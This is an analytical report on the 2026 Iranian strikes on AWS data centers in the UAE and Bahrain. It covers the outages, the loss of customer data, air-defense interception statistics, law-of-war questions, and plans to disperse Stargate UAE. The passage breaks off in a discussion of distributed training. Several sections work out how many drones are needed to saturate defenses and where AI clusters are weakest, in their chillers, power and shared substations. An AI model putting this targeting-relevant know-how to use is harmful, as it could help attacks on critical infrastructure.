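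AWS said roughly 60 of its services were disrupted, according to The Record. Each of these is an Amazon product that can support thousands of customers' applications. By the autumn, AWS's log listed more than 130 disrupted services in the UAE region, including Bedrock and SageMaker, which customers use to run and build AI models.

Engineers fixed some of this in software by changing S3 to work with fewer zones. By March 3, customers could store new files and read them back. Older files were harder to retrieve because full access depended on restoring the equipment in the damaged zones.

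The two UAE zones failed about 17 hours apart, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls their loss simultaneous. The paper concludes that the loss broke standard recovery plans, which is right for customers who kept everything in the UAE. A customer who had copied data to another region between the two failures would have lost much less.

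### The banks and companies affected

According to Tom's Hardware, three of the UAE's largest banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank) reported disruptions. So did the payments companies Hubpay and Alaan, the ride-hailing and delivery platform Careem, and Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyzes business data.

Most of the known harm was local. Chan describes the disruption as limited, in contrast to earlier AWS software failures that caused outages around the world. People in the Gulf trying to pay a bill or book a ride were the most likely to notice. Still, only a few drones were needed to shut down much of a region's cloud service.

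### What Iran said it was attacking

The critics' argument about physical exposure depends on an enemy choosing to attack data centers, and Iran said it had done so deliberately. According to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, the semi-official Fars News Agency reported on Telegram that the aim in Bahrain was to "identify the role" that such centers played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. This is an odd purpose for a drone strike, so the original may have meant something closer to "expose".

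Tom's Hardware reports that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that controls Iran's missiles, said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military workloads there. AWS declined to comment on the claim.

*Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* reports that the American military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS and did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. But AWS has data centers on several continents, so the military's use of AWS is not evidence of military work in Bahrain.

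Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that workloads at Impact Levels 4 and 5 stay in the United States, but that the strikes might have affected "contractor and non-operational data". The Pentagon uses those levels for sensitive unclassified data and Level 6 for secrets, although Tom's Hardware calls the Level 4 and 5 workloads classified. If Gorman is right, the Bahrain site probably held little of military value, though some contractors may have kept files there. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the site supported American operations in the war.

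Iran's claim that it aimed at the Bahrain site is plausible but unproven. AWS confirmed only that a drone struck nearby, and Iran would have reason to call the strike deliberate even if it was an accident. The drone may have been meant for another target, since Bahrain also hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet.

The evidence from the UAE is better in one respect, because AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two buildings in separate zones. The hits could still have been accidental, since Iran was firing at many places in the country. A photograph in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) shows smoke over Dubai's Jebel Ali port on March 1 after a reported strike. The Record mentions fires started by debris, which could have come from drones that air defenses had shot down.

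Even so, three damaging strikes on one company's sites in two countries within a day would be a large coincidence if none were deliberate. AWS began investigating the Bahrain failure and the second UAE failure three minutes apart, which is consistent with a coordinated attack, though a large wave of drones aimed at many targets could produce the same timing. At least some of the March damage was probably deliberate. Iran's later statements leave much less doubt that it is willing to attack Amazon, whatever its drone crews intended on March 1.

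### Later attacks in Bahrain

BTW Media's *AWS Bahrain Cloud Disrupted After Drone Activity* cites Reuters and Al Jazeera reports that AWS in Bahrain was disrupted again on March 24, the second time in a month that the war had affected AWS. Amazon attributed the disruption to drone activity in the area and did not say whether a drone had hit the building.

The next attack came around April 1, a day after the IRGC threatened American technology companies in the region. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026) reports that Iranian missiles hit the Hamala headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company, which hosts AWS equipment. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial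 Times report in which a person familiar with the situation said the strike had damaged Amazon's operations. Amazon would not discuss any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

On April 2 the IRGC said it had targeted an Amazon cloud center in Bahrain, one of seven sites it linked to the United States and Israel. It may have been claiming the previous day's strike. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the IRGC called the operation retaliation for assassinations. Iran had given a different reason in March. If Iran retaliates by attacking data centers because an American company owns them, a cloud provider can't make its sites safe by keeping military work out of them.

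The April damage to AWS's Bahrain region mattered more than the March damage because it disrupted a second availability zone, after which, AWS later wrote, the region became unavailable. AWS did not give the day of the disruption, but the attack of about April 1 is the obvious candidate. However, Kantrowitz (2026) reported on April 3 that an internal Amazon memo listed two zones as "hard down" across Dubai and Bahrain. If one was in each place, Bahrain's second zone may not have failed completely until later in the month.

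By the end of April, the United States and Iran were observing what Tom's Hardware called an uneasy truce, but some attacks continued. Mobile Europe described a drone attack that set fire to an oil zone in Fujairah, in the UAE, and an Iranian attack on an empty Emirati tanker in the Strait of Hormuz.

Sources differ on when the ceasefire began. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* dates it to June 17 and does not mention an April truce. The most likely explanation is that these were separate arrangements, and that the April truce had weakened or lapsed before June. The June ceasefire lasted about three weeks, collapsing after Iran allegedly attacked three ships in the Strait of Hormuz on July 7. Both sides then escalated, and an Iranian attack in Jordan on July 17 caused American casualties.

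On July 21 the IRGC claimed that several cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026). It again called the attack retaliation, this time for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran. Bahraini, American and Amazon officials did not respond, and *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (Aaj News, 2026) noted that nobody could independently verify the claim.

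Iran's claim of a July strike remains unconfirmed, and the amount of damage is unknown. AWS's services did not visibly change after July 21, but the Bahrain region had been offline since April, so even a direct hit would not have caused a new outage. In later notices, the company dated the damage to March and April and did not mention July.

On July 28 the US military said that Iran had broken a brief pause in the fighting by launching ballistic missiles at American forces, and that defenses had intercepted all of them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In mid-September, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) still described the situation as escalating and further attacks on AWS's data centers as likely.

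### The outage and the attempt at restoration

AWS's estimates of the repair time grew from hours to months. On the afternoon of the first strike, it expected recovery to be "multiple hours away", and on March 2 it expected at least a day. In an internal memo that Kantrowitz reported in early April, Amazon told employees that the damaged zones would be "unavailable for an extended period" and that neither region would have its normal redundancy. The memo also said that the company had no timeline for a return to normal operations, according to Morales in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*.

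On April 30 AWS announced that restoration would take several months and that it had suspended billing. The Bahrain region was unavailable, and the UAE region could not reliably support applications, although some still worked. Amazon did not immediately tell Reuters whether direct hits or nearby strikes had caused the damage, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

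Four and a half months later, on September 15, AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in the UAE zone hit on March 1 or only in the Bahrain region. AWS explained that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what it had designed its services to withstand.

| Zone | When it failed | Position after the September notices |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, mec1-az2 | March 1 | Data stored only there is lost |
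| UAE, mec1-az3 | March 2 | AWS is still working on recovery |
| UAE, mec1-az1 | Still running in March, listed as affected by September | AWS is still working on recovery |
| Bahrain, mes1-az2 | March 2 | Data stored only in the region is lost |
| Bahrain, second zone | April | Data stored only in the region is lost |
| Bahrain, remaining capacity | No separate failure announced | Data stored only in the region is lost |

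AWS has not explained what happened to the UAE zone that was working normally in March. A later strike could have damaged it, or its dependence on the other two zones could have disrupted it.

The word "only" limits the loss considerably, because a company with a copy of its files in Frankfurt could lose every server in Bahrain and keep its data. AWS wrote that most Bahrain customers had moved out before the second zone failed, and that most UAE customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It did not publish how many customers lost data or how much they lost. This is mixed evidence for the critics' argument. Most customers avoided a permanent loss by moving their work elsewhere, as defenders of Gulf siting would hope, but they depended on other regions having room for them.

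AWS is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and promised an update on restoring services there "in the coming months". It gave no reopening date for Bahrain but promised further news in early 2027. Sentivel's page *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which tracks AWS's status feed, still listed both regions under "major outage" in mid-November 2026, more than eight months after the first strike.

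## What the strikes show about a frontier AI cluster

Iran's strikes kept two Amazon cloud regions out of normal service for more than eight months, but they did not hit a frontier AI cluster. *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, calls the struck sites "non-AI" and notes that Stargate UAE was still under construction. That label is slightly too strong, because the strikes also disrupted Amazon's AI services, Bedrock and SageMaker. But the sites were general cloud facilities, and AI was one of more than a hundred products they supported.

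No company has reported that the attacks interrupted the training of a frontier model. On March 2, thousands of people lost access to Anthropic's Claude. The timing and pattern of the outage suggest an ordinary software failure, although a story quickly spread that the drones were to blame. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026), Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC, nearly six hours after AWS began investigating the second UAE failure. Feng's *Claude's Global Outage* (2026) argues that the drone story was probably wrong because the trouble was mainly in the website and login system, while the interface that other companies' software uses stayed largely available. Anthropic did find faults in parts of that interface.

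The critics' case about frontier compute therefore still depends on an inference from one kind of data center to another.

### Where an AI cluster differs from a cloud region

AWS spread its UAE region over three zones, and much of the region kept working until Iran had disabled two of them. Stargate UAE would put one gigawatt of capacity in one place, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. Marks explains that builders concentrate computing for economic reasons, because a single campus can share its power supply, cooling and fiber connections. He warns that one strike could then do several kinds of damage at once. An attacker would also have only one place to find and could send every drone there.

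The size of the campus offsets part of this risk. It would cover about 26 square kilometers, and a drone that burned out one building would leave most of the others standing. If each 200-megawatt stage had its own power and cooling, losing one would reduce Stargate UAE's capacity by a fifth. A hit on something the stages share, such as a substation, a gas pipeline or the main network link, could reduce it far more.

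Power and cooling are also the easiest parts to damage. Winter-Levy told the Financial Times, in a remark Kahn quotes, that "if you knock out some of the chillers you can take them fully offline". Chillers, which remove heat from a data center, usually stand in the open, as do generators and gas turbines. AI clusters depend on chillers more than ordinary data centers do, because a rack of AI chips produces many times the heat of a rack of ordinary servers and must shut down within minutes if the cooling stops.

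Backup power is a harder problem at this scale. Marks points out that a 5-gigawatt campus can't run on diesel. A large diesel generator supplies about 3 megawatts, so the campus would need more than 1,600 of them and enough fuel to run them for as long as the grid was down. The campus therefore depends on power stations that Iran or its allies can also attack. Nuclear power is one of the campus's planned sources. On May 17, a drone struck an electrical generator just outside the inner perimeter of the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant, according to The Daily Tribune's *UAE says air defenses intercept six hostile drones over past 48 hours* (2026).

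In one respect, moving work elsewhere is easier for an AI company than it was for Amazon's customers. Those customers had to recover their own data, and some had no copy outside the damaged region. A company that serves an AI model normally keeps copies of the weights at several sites, so it can redirect users' requests without recovering anything. But it needs spare advanced chips to handle them. A completed Stargate UAE would hold about 350,000, and few operators leave even a tenth of that number idle. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and other national security agencies have little slack to replace lost capacity, particularly in wartime.

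Demand for computing capacity outside the Gulf was large after the strikes. Atalan reports in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks. That is half the planned size of Stargate UAE, though providing that much capacity is much harder than inquiring about it.

Distance matters less than supporters of the Gulf suggest. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) puts the round trip for a signal between the Gulf and South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, against 150 to 200 from the East Coast of the United States. He considers this the difference between a service that feels instant and one that does not, which may be true of a spoken conversation. But a chatbot often needs several seconds to write an answer, and few users would notice another tenth or two of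 a second. If so, a company that lost a Gulf site could keep its customers in Mumbai by serving them from farther away, but it also had less reason to build in the Gulf.

Data laws can block a move abroad even when chips are available. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* reports that Gulf governments had required sensitive public data to stay inside their borders, so they could not legally follow Amazon's advice to move it out. An AI service using the same data would face the same restriction.

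Training is harder to move. Losing part of the cluster stops the whole run until engineers restart it on what remains. Operators limit the loss by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up 15 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits per second could send abroad in 20 minutes. An operator that regularly sent checkpoints abroad would lose hours of work rather than months. It would still need another cluster of similar size to continue the run, and any such cluster would probably be in use for other training.

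An attack that stopped a training run would also be less visible to the public than the AWS outage. People in the Gulf could not pay their bills on the afternoon AWS failed, but the public might not learn of a stopped training run until a model came out late, if at all.

Nobody has published an estimate of how long it would take to replace a destroyed frontier cluster in the Gulf. G42's first delivery gives a rough idea, since nearly six months passed between the American approval of the sale and the UAE's announcement of a first batch of chips. A replacement could arrive sooner, because part of that time went on security requirements and an unfinished building, and Nvidia might give the order priority. But Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE that autumn, and most of it was probably easier to buy than GB300s. The building would also need power and cooling again before new chips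 could run.

How much such a loss would hurt the United States depends on the Gulf's share of the world's frontier compute. The Epoch AI analysis notes that AI data centers are disproportionately in the United States, and its author doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10 percent of them. On that estimate, the American industry could survive the loss of every site in the region, but a company that had put its largest cluster in Abu Dhabi might be hurt much more.

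### What a 95 percent interception rate means for one site

Suppose air defenses stop 95 percent of drones and Iran aims 20 at one campus. Each drone has a 5 percent chance of getting through, so the expected number of hits is 20 × 0.05, or one. The chance that the defenses stop all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of at least one hit.

With 45 drones, the chance rises to 90 percent. To keep the risk from 20 drones to 10 percent, the defenders would need an interception rate of about 99.5 percent. Attackers can afford that many drones. An expert quoted in Axios contrasted a $20 billion data center with a $5,000 drone, and at that price 20 drones cost $100,000. Even at ten times that price, the attack would cost a tiny fraction of the value of the data center it could destroy.

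For the first 11 days of the war, the UAE's defense ministry regularly reported how many drones it had detected and how many it had failed to stop. In the table below, the figures for the first two days come from *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), those for March 6 from Emirates 24/7 (2026), and those for March 10 and the running total from Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs*. The count for the whole Gulf comes from Soliman. The last column applies each rate to an attack by 20 drones.

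| Period | Drones detected | Not intercepted | Share | Chance that at least one of 20 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, February 28 | 209 | 14 | 6.7% | 75% |
| UAE, March 1 | 332 | 21 | 6.3% | 73% |
| UAE, March 6 | 112 | 3 | 2.7% | 42% |
| UAE, March 10 | 35 | 9 | 25.7% | more than 99% |
| UAE, February 28 to March 10 | 1,475 | 90 | 6.1% | 72% |
| Gulf states, to May 6 | 5,208 | 253 | 4.9% | 63% |

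The March 1 total is the 311 drones the ministry said it intercepted plus the 21 that hit civilian targets. Iran first struck an AWS building that afternoon.

The later Emirati figures aren't reliable enough to extend the table. On March 11 the ministry reported 39 more drones and a total of 1,514 "intercepted", according to Aletihad. That total equals the 1,475 drones detected by March 10 plus the 39, so it apparently includes the 90 that had got through. A later total of 2,256 drones "engaged", in Nukta's *UAE says air defenses detected no Iranian missiles or drones*, probably has the same problem. The Gulf-wide count may understate the failures if it draws on totals like these. It is also incomplete, because the UAE was intercepting missiles and drones again in July, according to Pavithran's *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats*.

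Even an accurate national average could overstate or understate the risk to one defended site. Some of the drones that got through fell into the sea or landed where they did little harm, so the average overstates the number of damaging hits. A campus with its own interceptors might also do better than the country as a whole. Soliman himself writes that defending an entire country is typically harder than defending a small area.

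But an attacker can choose the moment and send many drones at once. If the defenders run short of ready interceptors, the rate for that hour could be far worse than the average. The calculation above assumes that each drone's fate is independent of the others', which would not hold in that case. Failures would cluster, so for the same average there would be more attacks with no hits and more with several. The Emirati rate varied nearly tenfold between March 6 and March 10, although 35 drones is a small sample.

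The attack on Barakah helps check whether important sites do better than average, because a nuclear plant is presumably among the best-defended places in the country. Iran's allies may have launched it, since the UAE traced the drones to Iraq. The defenders stopped two of the three drones. If they failed to stop 5 percent of drones on average, the chance of at least one getting through would have been only 14 percent. One attack can't establish a rate, but this one is a reason to doubt that important sites always do better than average.

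Successful interceptions can do damage too. Atalan notes that one over Dubai dropped shrapnel on an Oracle building, though the damage was limited.

Soliman concludes from the Gulf-wide figures that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible". This is too optimistic if it means preventing every hit on a campus. A 95 percent rate is impressive for a country under attack from thousands of drones, but a campus that Iran deliberately targeted could expect some hits over a long war. How much of the campus keeps running after a hit would then matter, and that depends on its layout as well as its air defenses.

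### How analysts read the strikes

The strikes fit well with the warning Yacoubian and Zabin gave before the war in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. They confirmed that Iran would attack data centers and that some weapons would get through, but they did not show what effect losing scarce AI chips would have.

Winter-Levy called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and told the Financial Times that such attacks would not be limited to the Middle East. A wider threat would be more dangerous, but it would weaken the case against the Gulf in particular, since leaving Abu Dhabi helps only if the alternative is harder to reach. Axios reports that American data centers could also be vulnerable to physical strikes or cyberattacks. But Iran can't hit Texas with a Shahed drone fired from its own territory, so American sites are still harder for Iran to reach.

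Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In May he accepted that the attacks were deliberate and meant to frighten investors, but argued that the attacks had failed because the Gulf's capital, energy and location had not changed. Sovereign funds can wait decades for a return, he wrote, and states tend to invest more in a strategic industry when an enemy threatens it. His examples were Ukraine's defense companies, South Korea's industrial program after President Nixon signaled a partial withdrawal of American troops, and Taiwan's chip industry.

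These examples support his prediction that Gulf governments will keep building, but they are less helpful to an American company deciding where to put its best chips. Taiwan built its chip industry under the threat of an invasion that has not happened, and Ukraine's arms makers had customers because of the war. Soliman also acknowledged that Iranian attacks on power plants could undermine the energy advantage, and that American cloud companies tolerate less risk than Abu Dhabi does. In July he returned to the argument in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026), rejecting the idea that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

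Other analysts made similar forecasts. Alexander (2026) finished an optimistic paper just before the fighting and published it in April under a title that kept its main conclusion, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*. Atalan expected delays and more backups outside the region rather than a retreat. None of this contradicts Winter-Levy, because the Gulf can remain a good place for Emirati investors to build even if the United States would be unwise to depend on it.

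The disagreement about Iran's motives matters more for a frontier cluster. Responsible Statecraft blames Washington, saying it pressed Gulf states to choose American technology over Chinese and then used the same infrastructure for military operations. Its evidence is that the US military used Claude during the war and that Claude runs on AWS. Joseph Farsakh likewise writes in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* that the AWS infrastructure hosting Gulf banks was also processing American targeting data.

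Neither article shows that this work ran in the UAE or Bahrain. Both make the point in almost the same sentence, so they should not count as separate confirmation. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a detailed legal analysis, found no public information that any military used these particular sites.

Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) suggests that Iran may instead have wanted to shake the global economy and attack a symbol of cooperation between the Gulf and the United States. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly told Axios that the attacks were a way to raise the cost of fighting Iran. Iran has given both military and retaliatory reasons. After the attack it claimed on July 21, it said it had struck because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence, according to Goldman's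 *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

If Iran mainly cares about military use, an operator could lower the risk by keeping military work out of its Gulf sites and letting outsiders verify this. If Iran wants economic damage and publicity, excluding military work would achieve little, and Stargate UAE, the largest and most famous American AI campus outside the United States, would be a better target than an ordinary cloud building. The second motive seems more likely, given how many airports, hotels and ports Iran also attacked. A mixture of the two is even more likely, and it would put Stargate UAE at risk even if the campus did no military work.

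### What happened to the insurance argument

Cook had described the belief that American AI investment would protect the Gulf states. Farsakh asked instead whether alignment with Washington had caused the threat, observing that the UAE, which had tied itself most closely to Israel and the United States, suffered more than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which had kept more distance.

That pattern is suggestive, but it covers too few countries to separate alignment from other causes. The UAE lies just across the Gulf from Iran, hosts American forces and has the region's best-known commercial center. Keeping a distance from Washington's policies also offered limited protection, since Farsakh himself reports that strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan complex stopped liquefied natural gas production there. Iran would very likely have attacked the UAE even without American data centers there.

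The strikes did more to weaken the idea that computing deters an enemy. Iran attacked buildings belonging to one of the largest American companies, and its list of technology targets in the region also included G42. Responsible Statecraft notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on the list, and attributes its inclusion to its choice of American partners. More frontier compute might deter Iran better, but it would also give Iran more to threaten, and nothing in the war suggests that deterrence would increase more than the incentive to attack.

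Cook's argument also assumed that Washington would take care of places where its companies had a lot at stake. But according to both Farsakh and Responsible Statecraft, the United States and Israel started the war without giving the Gulf governments a meaningful say. Any influence Gulf rulers gained from the AI projects did not include a veto over a war that endangered those projects.

The other half of the argument, that the United States would help after an attack, is harder to judge. Goldman writes that the United States responded to the attacks on data centers by striking an Iranian one. That is some evidence that Washington treats such attacks as its own concern. But retaliation does not restore a ruined data center, and American forces were already fighting Iran for other reasons.

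The UAE has not publicly changed its mind. Ambassador Otaiba said at a conference in Washington in early May that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. Farsakh describes advisers in Gulf governments who privately doubt the bargain, but he expects those governments to seek more independence within the partnership rather than leave it. Gulf states might reasonably keep buying American technology for its own sake even after they stop expecting it to protect them.

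### When the law of war allows an attack on a data center

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, so a data center is a lawful target only if it qualifies as a military objective. To qualify, the site must make an effective contribution to military action, and damaging it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran never joined the treaty that contains this wording, but Just Security explains that the same rules bind it as customary law.

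A data center is a lawful target only if that particular building serves a military or is about to, and the attacker must have good grounds to believe this before striking. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough to establish this. Iran's reported aim of identifying the data centers' role weakens its legal case, because it suggests Iran did not already know what that role was. If no military was using the sites or about to use them, the strikes were unlawful.

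Mixed civilian and military use makes it harder to decide whether a data center is a lawful target. Once a building contributes to military action, the dominant view treats all of it as a military objective, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). SMEX, a digital rights group, says data centers should not be lawful targets at all, and urges governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming so.

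An attack on a military objective is still illegal if the attacker fails to take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, or if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible building as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. Under either view, the expected harm includes patients losing urgent medical care because a system fails, but not people being unable to open a banking app.

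An attack on a frontier AI cluster could be easier to justify than one on a storage site. If a military keeps copies of its files in several data centers, destroying one gains the attacker little. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that such backups do not affect whether an attack offers a military advantage, but Just Security counts them when weighing how large the advantage is. Chips running AI for military operations are harder to replace, so destroying them could bring a considerable advantage and justify more civilian harm. A cluster would not become a lawful target just because it once trained a model that an army now uses. States that use commercial data centers must take practicable steps to protect civilians, such as running military work in separate buildings.

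## Iran's threat to Stargate UAE and the plan to disperse the campus

By March 12, 2026, less than two weeks after the first strikes on Amazon, Iran had published a list of technology sites it might attack next through the IRGC-linked news agency Tasnim. According to Euronews (2026), Tasnim called the sites "enemy technology infrastructure" and linked them to seven American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. All Israel News' *Iran names Google, Amazon, Microsoft as targets in widening regional conflict* counts 29 offices, data centers and research hubs on the list, in Qatar, Israel, the UAE and Bahrain.

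Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) treats the list as confirmation that Iran was deliberately attacking data infrastructure. But the sites in Tel Aviv included ordinary offices of Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, so the list is better evidence of hostility to American technology companies in general. G42 was not among the seven, but according to Anadolu Agency (2026), it was on a longer list of 18 companies that Telegram channels linked to the IRGC circulated a few weeks later.

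### The April video and its condition

On April 3, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an IRGC spokesman, released a video that showed Stargate UAE. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes a blurred satellite view of the desert that gives way to night-vision footage of the campus.

Iran's threat was conditional. DataCentreNews UK's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026) quotes Zolfaghari as promising retaliation "should the USA proceed with its threats concerning Iran's power plant facilities". The Next Web's account of the condition also includes desalination plants, which Trump had threatened to bomb as well.

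The threat was less specific than headlines made it sound. According to TechSpot, Zolfaghari promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of a class of targets, including power plants and the IT facilities of any company with American shareholders, and the video used Stargate UAE as the example. The Next Web reports that he used those words about the campus itself. It also says that the IRGC had never before singled out a particular installation, which is hard to reconcile with Tasnim's list of 29 locations.

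Cook had described a belief that American investment in Gulf AI would deter Iran, but in April Iran tried to use that investment to deter the United States from bombing Iranian power plants. Stargate UAE was useful to Iran even before it had any chips, because American companies had already committed money and reputation to it. The UAE would have suffered the retaliation, though it had little control over whether Washington bombed the plants.

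Iran had not carried out the threat by April 6, and Small Wars Journal referred to a "recent ceasefire" on April 9. No public evidence shows that the video influenced the American decision to stop.

The condition was arguably met in July, when the United States struck the nuclear plant that Iran was building at Darkhovin. Iran said it retaliated against Amazon in Bahrain. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a September Bloomberg article by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers there after the claim. The images make Iran's account of the July strike more credible, although some of the damage could date from the spring. Iran may have spared Stargate UAE because Darkhovin was unfinished and supplied no power, because Bahrain was easier to hit, or because it wanted to keep the larger threat in reserve.

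An attack on the campus would also have achieved less in 2026 than it could later. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* gives three plausible reasons for Iran to attack data centers: to impose economic costs on the Gulf and the United States, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to disturb daily life. Only the economic reason applied to Stargate UAE in April, because the campus was still under construction and supported no military software or banking apps. The other two could apply once its chips are running.

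### What Reuters reported in September

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for AI infrastructure before the video appeared, soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report of September 11. Its six anonymous sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who had been briefed on the discussions.

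Four of the six people said that the 5-gigawatt project would now probably be a network of data centers across the UAE instead of one 10-square-mile campus. Two of the people said that construction of the first phase would go ahead at the original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the rest would probably be spread out. The six did not all describe the same protective measures, and some seem closer to adoption than others.

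| Reported measure | People who described it | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network of sites across the UAE | Four | Likely |
| Some facilities underground | Four | Under consideration |
| Most sensitive data inside mountains | Two | Under consideration |
| Interceptors and jamming equipment | Three | Being added to the redesign |
| Blast-resistant concrete | One | Likely |
| Backup power and cooling | One | Likely |

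Reuters could not determine how close the officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. Some later coverage dropped this uncertainty. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) acknowledges in its text that the plan may not be final, but its headline presents the split as a fact. It also says that the UAE acted "after Iran named it as a target", although the review began before the April video.

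G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its specifics were "subject to continuous review". That is consistent with the account of two of Reuters' sources, who described G42 finishing the first buildings on schedule while officials redesign everything that comes after them. OpenAI reported "good progress" without addressing the redesign. The Emirati technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

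The Reuters report is credible on the plan's general direction, since several people in different positions gave similar accounts and the March strikes provided an obvious motive. It is much less credible on the details, because Reuters did not identify any of its six sources as an Emirati official, and a person briefed on a discussion may not know which options the government will pay for.

### What dispersal would protect

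Dispersal limits how much capacity one successful attack can disable. In the earlier example of 20 drones, of which 5 percent get through on average, a single one-gigawatt site had a 64 percent chance of at least one hit. If the same gigawatt is split among five sites and four drones go to each, each site has a 19 percent chance of being hit (1 − 0.95⁴). On the pessimistic assumption that any hit shuts down a whole site, the expected loss falls from 64 percent of the capacity to 19 percent, even though the expected number of hits is one in both cases.

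Spreading the air defenses over five sites might let more drones through. If the share getting through doubled to 10 percent, the expected loss would be 34 percent, still well below the figure for a single site. But the assumption that one hit shuts down a whole site exaggerates the benefit of dispersal. A single large campus would gain some of the same protection by giving each group of buildings its own power and cooling.

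The loss of two Amazon zones in the UAE within a day shows that dispersal within the country has limits. New sites elsewhere in the UAE would be farther apart but still within reach of the same weapons, so they would protect well against a single raid but much less against a campaign lasting months. To withstand a long campaign, an operator needs spare chips outside the Gulf.

Soliman had recommended much of this in May, four months before the Reuters report. He urged the Gulf states to avoid concentrating gigawatts of capacity in one cluster and to design in protection from the start. Dispersal is a concession that the 2025 design was too exposed, as the few critics who wrote about drones had warned. It doesn't imply that the region is the wrong place for frontier compute, since Soliman recommended it while arguing that the Gulf should keep building.

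A network of smaller sites would also be harder to build and run, because each would need its own land, grid connection, fiber, guards, spare parts and technicians on call day and night. At full capacity, the project could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Spreading that load would make the project less dependent on any one substation, but the sites would still share a national grid unless each had its own power plant.

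Small sites are not necessarily quick to build, either. Khazna, the G42 company building the Abu Dhabi campus, also has a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, another emirate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which tracks the project's construction, says the Ajman building was delayed by more than a year. One late project doesn't show that dispersal causes delays, but it is a reason not to assume that five small sites would be ready sooner than one large one.

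### Can a training run be split across sites?

Distances within the UAE hardly matter to people using a finished model. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip to a site 200 kilometers away adds only about two milliseconds.

Training is more demanding because engineers usually divide the model in a large run among a group of chips, which have to exchange data at every layer, many times in each training step. Even two milliseconds for each exchange would leave the chips idle much of the time.

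But engineers can also give every site a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training data. Each site computes proposed adjustments to the weights, called gradients, and the sites combine them once per step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, the gradients take up 2 terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second would need 160 seconds to send them. A hundred such links would need 1.6 seconds, which is manageable if a step takes about ten seconds, especially since part of the transfer can happen while the chips are still calculating.

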